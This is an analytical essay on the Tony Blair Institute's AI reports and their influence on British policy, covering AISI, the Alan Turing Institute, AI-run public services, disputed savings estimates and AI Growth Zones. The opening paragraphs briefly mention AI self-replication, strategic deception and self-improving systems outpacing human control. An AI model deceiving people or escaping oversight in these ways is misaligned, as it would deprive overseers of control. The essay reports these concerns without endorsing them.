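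They also listed abilities that governments might ban outright, including self-replication, strategic deception and helping to make biological weapons. They thought highly capable agentic AI, which acts for itself instead of assisting a person, might prove too dangerous to allow. However, the government's October 2026 package included £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use agentic AI to defend British networks.

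AISI now has some of the advisory role proposed for Sentinel. In November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on the growing risks of AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. This is similar to the forecasting that Sentinel was meant to do.

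Burnham responded by calling for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes to agree while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Among other things, he wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but he asked the companies to cooperate and did not announce a power to compel them. The compact is much closer to the loose statement of principles in the June 2023 report than to an atomic energy agency for AI.

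### Did the report influence the government?

The Tony Blair Institute probably does not deserve credit for the idea of AISI, despite AISI's resemblance to Sentinel. The Taskforce existed two months before the report, whose authors praised the government for creating it. The clearest similarity between AISI and Sentinel, a small expert team inside the state working closely with AI companies, was already part of the Taskforce. AISI lacks most of the features that were new in Sentinel, such as a budget to rival DeepMind's, ARIA's legal freedoms and a route to compulsory access.

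The February report is slightly more likely to have influenced ministers, since Kakkad and his co-authors cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model two months before ministers copied it for AI. But ministers had run the Vaccine Taskforce themselves and had little need for a think tank to suggest it. The June report may still have strengthened the position of officials who wanted a technical body. Showing that would take testimony or documents from the people who made the decision.

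### The Alan Turing Institute

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted to wind down the Turing's AI work and give the money to Sentinel, leaving the institute with digital twins, which are computer models of physical things such as bridges or engines. They wrote that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They argued that lack of money was not a sufficient excuse, because the Canadian institute Mila and the open-source group EleutherAI had made progress on fairly low budgets.

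Sir Adrian Smith, then the Turing's director, called the comments "ill-informed" and said the Tony Blair Institute had not consulted widely, Times Higher Education reported. He pointed to the Turing's work with industry, charities and the public sector, and said it was "uniquely placed" to give the government technical advice. He fairly defended its applied research, which covered fields such as health and the environment, but did not answer the complaint that the national AI institute had paid too little attention to language models.

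Later reviews also found serious faults, though mostly different ones. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the Turing's main public funder, published an outside panel's findings in its *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). The panel rated some of the research as internationally leading but thought the institute's governance hindered its national role, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, nonetheless continued to fund the Turing, agreeing a five-year package of £100 million in 2024, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. That is £20 million a year, less than a third of what AISI receives.

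In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, pressed the Alan Turing Institute to concentrate on defence. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that September that she would leave, after unrest over job cuts and cancelled projects. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO*, Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, said the narrower focus might exclude many researchers.

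UKRI backed the change of direction in 2026, when its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence. The review found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory". George Williamson took over as chief executive in May, and by the end of November a further review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The Turing has therefore kept its AI work, but its purpose is much narrower than when Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed taking that work away.

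## AI in public services and the institute's influence on Labour

The Tony Blair Institute's first AI reports were mostly about computers and laboratories. In 2024 it turned to how public services would use the technology, in a series called *Governing in the Age of AI*. Iosad, Railton and Westgarth wrote the first paper with Faculty, and Kakkad contributed. It came out on 20 May, two days before Rishi Sunak called a general election, and included a plan for the next government's first 100 days.

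Whittaker writes in *The challenges and opportunities of local government and AI* that later papers covered local government and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits.

### A government run with AI

Iosad and his co-authors thought public services were stuck in a "doom loop" in which pay fell behind the private sector, good staff left, backlogs grew, and nobody had time to fix the underlying problems.

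By 2030, they hoped, every citizen would have a "digital public assistant" that worked out which services they were entitled to and offered those services without making them fill in a form. Portugal already does this for one benefit, using government and energy-company records to enrol people in a cheaper tariff. Civil servants would have AI tools to sort cases, answer freedom of information requests and monitor contracts. Ministers could try out policies on a "National Policy Twin", a computer model that draws on data from across government.

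Under the proposed principle of "earned autonomy", an AI system would gain more freedom as it proved reliable. At first it would shadow an official, reaching its own decision on each case while the official decided separately. If it was accurate, it would start proposing decisions for an official to approve. A mature system would make most decisions itself, and officials would review a random 10 per cent.

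The shadowing stage is a good idea because it shows how often the system and the official disagree before anyone's benefits depend on the system. Full autonomy is riskier. If a system decided a million cases a year and got 1 per cent wrong, officials would see only about 1,000 of the 10,000 mistakes. They would learn that the system had a fault, but most of the people affected would have to notice the mistake themselves and complain. The proposals include some protection, since every decision would have a named official and people could opt out of automated ones.

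### Data, identity and a team in Number 10

All this depends on departments being able to use each other's records. The authors proposed a "Bezos mandate", requiring every government digital service to give other services a secure, documented way to access its data. To protect privacy, a department would often receive only a yes-or-no answer. It could learn that someone was over 65, for example, without seeing their date of birth. One Login, the government's single account for public services, would store people's preferences and could grow into the digital assistant.

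The institute also wanted a national digital ID, which it expected to bring in £2 billion a year through less benefit fraud and better tax collection, according to Dunton (2024) in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*.

An "AI Mission Control" in Number 10, the prime minister's office, would run the programme under a chief executive and pay AI specialists at least 75 per cent of what companies pay. The authors also asked the National Audit Office, which checks whether public money is well spent, to accept that some projects would fail. Like the science unit that Kakkad and his co-authors proposed in 2023, Mission Control would depend on a prime minister staying interested and in office.

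Some of the quick gains they promised are doubtful. They claimed that better sorting of cases could clear the backlog of new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in ten months for less than £100,000. They assumed a backlog of 233,000 and a 30 per cent rise in decisions. Even with that rise, clearing the backlog would take about a year on the annual totals they give, 935,000 new claims and 894,000 decisions. Their cost estimate covers only the fee for running OpenAI's GPT-4 on each application, roughly 10p a time, and leaves out building the software and training staff.

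The evidence for faster decisions came from the National Crime Agency, where AI helped analysts sort intelligence about organised crime. It may not apply to the Department for Work and Pensions, which has to decide every claim and can't set weak ones aside as an analyst can with leads.

### How the institute calculated the savings

The May paper's headline figure of £40 billion a year came from work by the Central Digital and Data Office, a government team. Iosad and his co-authors variously described this work as finding that AI could improve up to a third of public-sector tasks, replace at least a third of routine tasks, or automate about a third of all tasks. These are very different claims, since improving a task might save only a few minutes.

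The calculation used the most generous version, which valued the gain at £58 billion a year, about a third of the £176 billion that the public sector outside local government spends on staff. The authors assumed the gains would build up between 2025 and 2029 to a total of £200 billion, an average of £40 billion a year. They presented this as the saving after costs, but subtracting their estimated £9.2 billion in total costs leaves about £38 billion a year.

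Seven weeks later the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) gave a more detailed estimate. It started from O*NET, an American database of nearly 20,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations. GPT-4 classified each task by features that affect whether AI can do it. The researchers put those classifications into a second prompt, and GPT-4 then chose a type of AI tool for the task, estimated how much time the tool would save and judged whether it would be worth the cost.

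The Tony Blair Institute used the same method for private companies in November and explained the remaining steps in *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024). The researchers weighted each task by its share of working time to get a figure for each occupation. They then matched the occupations to the Labour Force Survey, which records what jobs people in Britain do.

The Tony Blair Institute concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of working time. It then excluded 2.3 million workers in professions with severe shortages, such as doctors, nurses and some teachers, assuming that AI would reduce their unpaid overtime instead of their numbers. That lowered the saving to a sixth. The institute valued this at £41 billion, close to the £40 billion that is a sixth of the £240 billion wage bill. Subtracting running costs of about £4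 billion a year left £37 billion.

The time saved would reduce spending only if the government cut jobs. The institute put the reduction at around a million workers, and Dunton reports 1.15 million over two decades, with £24 billion in redundancy payments. Because the shortage professions would be spared, a million cuts would come from the other 3.7 million or so public employees, more than one in four of them. Keeping these workers might improve services, but it would not free up £41 billion for other spending.

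The two headline figures look as if they confirm each other. In fact the papers disagree enormously about the first five years:

| | May 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Government estimate covering a third of tasks | GPT-4's ratings of tasks |
| Annual saving before costs | £40 billion, averaged over five years | £41 billion, once fully in use |
| Annual cost in the first five years | £1.8 billion | £4 billion |
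| Total gain after costs in five years | About £190 billion | £15 billion |

Most of the twelvefold gap between the May and July estimates comes from the speed of the rollout. The rest arises because the May paper counted all productivity gains, while the July one counted cash. In July the institute allowed two parliamentary terms, which is still ambitious for a change across the whole public sector. A minister planning a budget should have used the £15 billion figure.

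### Asking AI what AI can do

The method behind the July estimate quickly drew ridicule from reporters. 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who compared the method to shaking a Magic 8 ball, a fortune-telling toy. She said that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways would not make its answers reliable.

The institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results", according to PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024). Its researchers had written rules for GPT-4 and refined them on about 200 tasks, comparing the answers with expert assessments and published experiments. Blair had told his audience that such figures could not be precise. The full version of *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* describes this use of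 ChatGPT as a form of "the wisdom of the crowd", because the model had learned from so much human writing.

That defence is weak. Combining many people's judgements works well when they judge independently and their errors cancel out, but GPT-4's errors may all lean the same way, and asking it again will not reveal them. The check on 200 tasks is better evidence, though it covers only about 1 per cent of the database. The institute also compared its results for two occupations with an experiment on similar work. Its estimates of time saved, 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project managers, were close to the experiment's. This gives some support to the estimates for that kind of office work, but it is little evidence about the work of prison officers or planning inspectors.

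Card's criticism in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* is more useful. He points out that an earlier OpenAI study had used human raters alongside GPT-4, and that the institute published too little detail for anyone to repeat its work. He also doubts that human experts would have done much better. Someone who compiles drainage data for a landscaping plan probably uses some kind of AI already, and a better tool would change the task itself. It is hard for a person or a machine to judge from a one-line description how much of such a task AI could do.

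AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4 rated these tasks, so the potential time saving may now be more than a fifth of working time. The institute's estimate is out of date in that respect, but this does not make it a more reliable forecast of savings.

### What government trials found

Trials have found much smaller savings. In June 2025 the Government Digital Service reported on 20,000 civil servants who had used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. A fifth of the day would be 90 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to the institute, which counted every kind of AI, including software built for particular jobs. But the 26 minutes is the staff's own estimate, and people are poor judges of how much time they save.

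The Department for Business and Trade published its own evaluation of Copilot later in 2025. Staff liked the tool and reported saving time on writing and summarising, but the evaluators found no firm evidence that the department had become more productive. Staff may use the minutes they save through the day to check the AI's work or do other tasks slightly better, neither of which reduces the wage bill.

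Companies tend to offer success stories. Microsoft quotes a DWP work coach who used Copilot to help a self-employed woman with her social media posts. The woman then gained seven bookings in a week. Microsoft also cites Alan Turing Institute research finding that AI could support up to 41 per cent of public-sector tasks. That is close to the Tony Blair Institute's figure of 40 per cent, but AI could support a task without saving time on it.

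The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) concluded that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. The AI Security Institute has piloted a better method, which also takes tasks from O*NET but has people carry them out under controlled conditions. If the Tony Blair Institute had tested even a few hundred tasks this way, its estimate would have been much harder to mock.

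### Did Labour take its plan from the institute?

Five days after Labour won the July 2024 election, Blair told his institute's annual conference that a country with little money had "only one game changer", which was technology. The following month Clarke (2024) reported in Politico that a "tight knot of Blairite ministers" was carrying his vision forward. Ministers who share Blair's enthusiasm may have got their policies elsewhere, so dates and wording are better evidence of the institute's influence.

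The closest match between the Tony Blair Institute's proposals and government policy comes from a nuclear report that Kakkad co-wrote. The institute published the report, which recommended "AI growth zones", on 2 December 2024. Six weeks later, the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed AI Growth Zones.

But the government had commissioned the plan in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and asked him to deliver his recommendations that September. If he kept roughly to that timetable, the zones may have been in his draft before the nuclear report appeared. The idea was also older than the report. In November 2024, *Inference Magazine*, a small British publication on AI policy, called for "special compute zones" with easier planning for data centres.

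The two sets of zones also differ. Kakkad and his co-authors wanted simpler planning and environmental permits for nuclear plants that would power data centres, while the government's zones are for the data centres themselves, whatever their source of electricity. The shared name does not by itself show which side took it from the other. Officials could change the plan's text until January, so they may have taken the name from Kakkad's team, but the team may equally have picked it up from people working on the plan.

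A more substantial match involves the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for departments. In May 2024 Iosad and his co-authors asked the next government to merge the two during its first 100 days, and Labour brought both into the science department within days of taking office. However, it did not put them in Number 10, and the speed of the decision suggests that Labour had prepared it before the election. The plan's advice to "scan, pilot, scale" also resembles what Kakkad and his co-authors proposed in 2023 for an Advanced Procurement Agency, although the plan does not propose such an agency.

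Personal links are stronger evidence. Iosad and his co-authors thank Clifford for reviewing the May 2024 paper, along with Sir Patrick Vallance, who became science minister that July. Clifford had therefore read the institute's proposals for AI in the state before he started writing the government's plan. Reviewers also give advice, so some of the paper's ideas may have been Clifford's.

Staff moves add little to the case for the institute's influence. Kirsty Innes, who had worked on technology policy at the institute, became an adviser to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, in September 2025, eight months after the plan came out. In ministerial records, businesses made up 79.3 per cent of the organisations in ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026). Companies that wanted faster planning could therefore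 ask ministers for it themselves. No minister appears to have credited the institute with the zones.

Blair has campaigned longest on digital identity, having tried to introduce identity cards as prime minister. Keir Starmer announced a national digital ID scheme in September 2025, over a year after the institute renewed its call for one. The institute had certainly kept the idea under discussion, but Starmer presented the scheme mainly as a way to stop illegal working, which was not the institute's main argument in 2024.

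### Ellison, Oracle and Faculty

Critics of the institute's AI work often point to its largest donor, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the American software and cloud company Oracle. Ellison had reportedly given more than $100 million by mid-2024, according to *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study*, an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk. The article cites Aaron Bastani of the left-wing outlet Novara Media, who argued that Oracle would profit from the data centres the institute's plans require. In 2025 an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* put donations and pledges from Ellison's foundation at more than $300 million. The institute has said it remains intellectually independent.

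Two of the institute's papers mention Oracle, but neither gives it an advantage over Microsoft or Amazon. In one, Iosad and his co-authors list Oracle first among four cloud companies from which the government should seek good rates, and their acknowledgements do not mention Ellison's money. The other, the nuclear report, cites Oracle's plan to power a data centre with three small reactors. Both papers also name Oracle's competitors, and Iosad and his co-authors want departments to choose their own suppliers to increase competition.

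The more plausible worry is that a think tank with this donor will find it easy to believe that governments need more data and computing power. The institute should declare the donation in every paper that recommends buying either. Even then, readers could not know what it would have recommended without the money.

Faculty has a more direct interest because it sells AI to governments. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, and Blair signed the foreword to the May 2024 paper. The paper praises a forecasting system that Faculty built for the NHS and relies on Faculty for some of its evidence, including the National Crime Agency result. It also recommends that departments work with private AI firms on most of their new tools. Faculty's name is on the cover, so readers can at least take its interest into account.

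### The zones in practice

Announcements about the AI Growth Zones have been more impressive than the building work. In September 2025 Starmer's government said a zone in the North East was set to attract up to £20 billion. EuropeanPowell, who advised the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption on its report about the zones, writes that the group learned through a freedom of information request that the figure was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the announcement, and no more were planned.

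Lanarkshire, in Scotland, has made firmer progress. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced that the computer maker Dell would open a Scottish base, and said the zone would support more than 3,400 jobs. The jobs figure is a forecast, though, and data centres usually employ few people once built.

Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) criticises the government for going ahead with the zones without a national public consultation. The original idea invites this problem because a zone speeds up construction partly by settling objections in advance. Residents who have no say when ministers design the scheme may get little chance to object later.

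Andy Burnham's government has kept the zones but seems more worried about local opposition. In October 2026 it was considering a "covenant" requiring data centres to invest in nearby communities (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). This would add to developers' costs in a country where electricity is already expensive, but a town that benefits from a data centre is less likely to fight it.

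The HM Treasury package announced that month also promised to spread the benefits of AI to "every postcode" and to help British AI firms grow. Burnham has publicly emphasised keeping people in control of AI more than the institute's 2024 papers did. That could become a practical disagreement if departments want to let mature systems decide most cases, as Iosad and his co-authors proposed.

The institute does not think it has won the government over. In a January 2026 press release, it said Britain's model of government was "no longer capable of delivering" (Tony Blair Institute, 2026). The release announced a paper with a foreword by David Blunkett and John Reid, who both served in Blair's cabinet. The institute's *Reimagined State* page carries an essay by Blair warning that Labour is "playing with fire" over its future, and an article arguing that AI cannot transform government until departments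 put their data in order. Iosad and his co-authors had asked for the work on data to begin in the new government's first 100 days.
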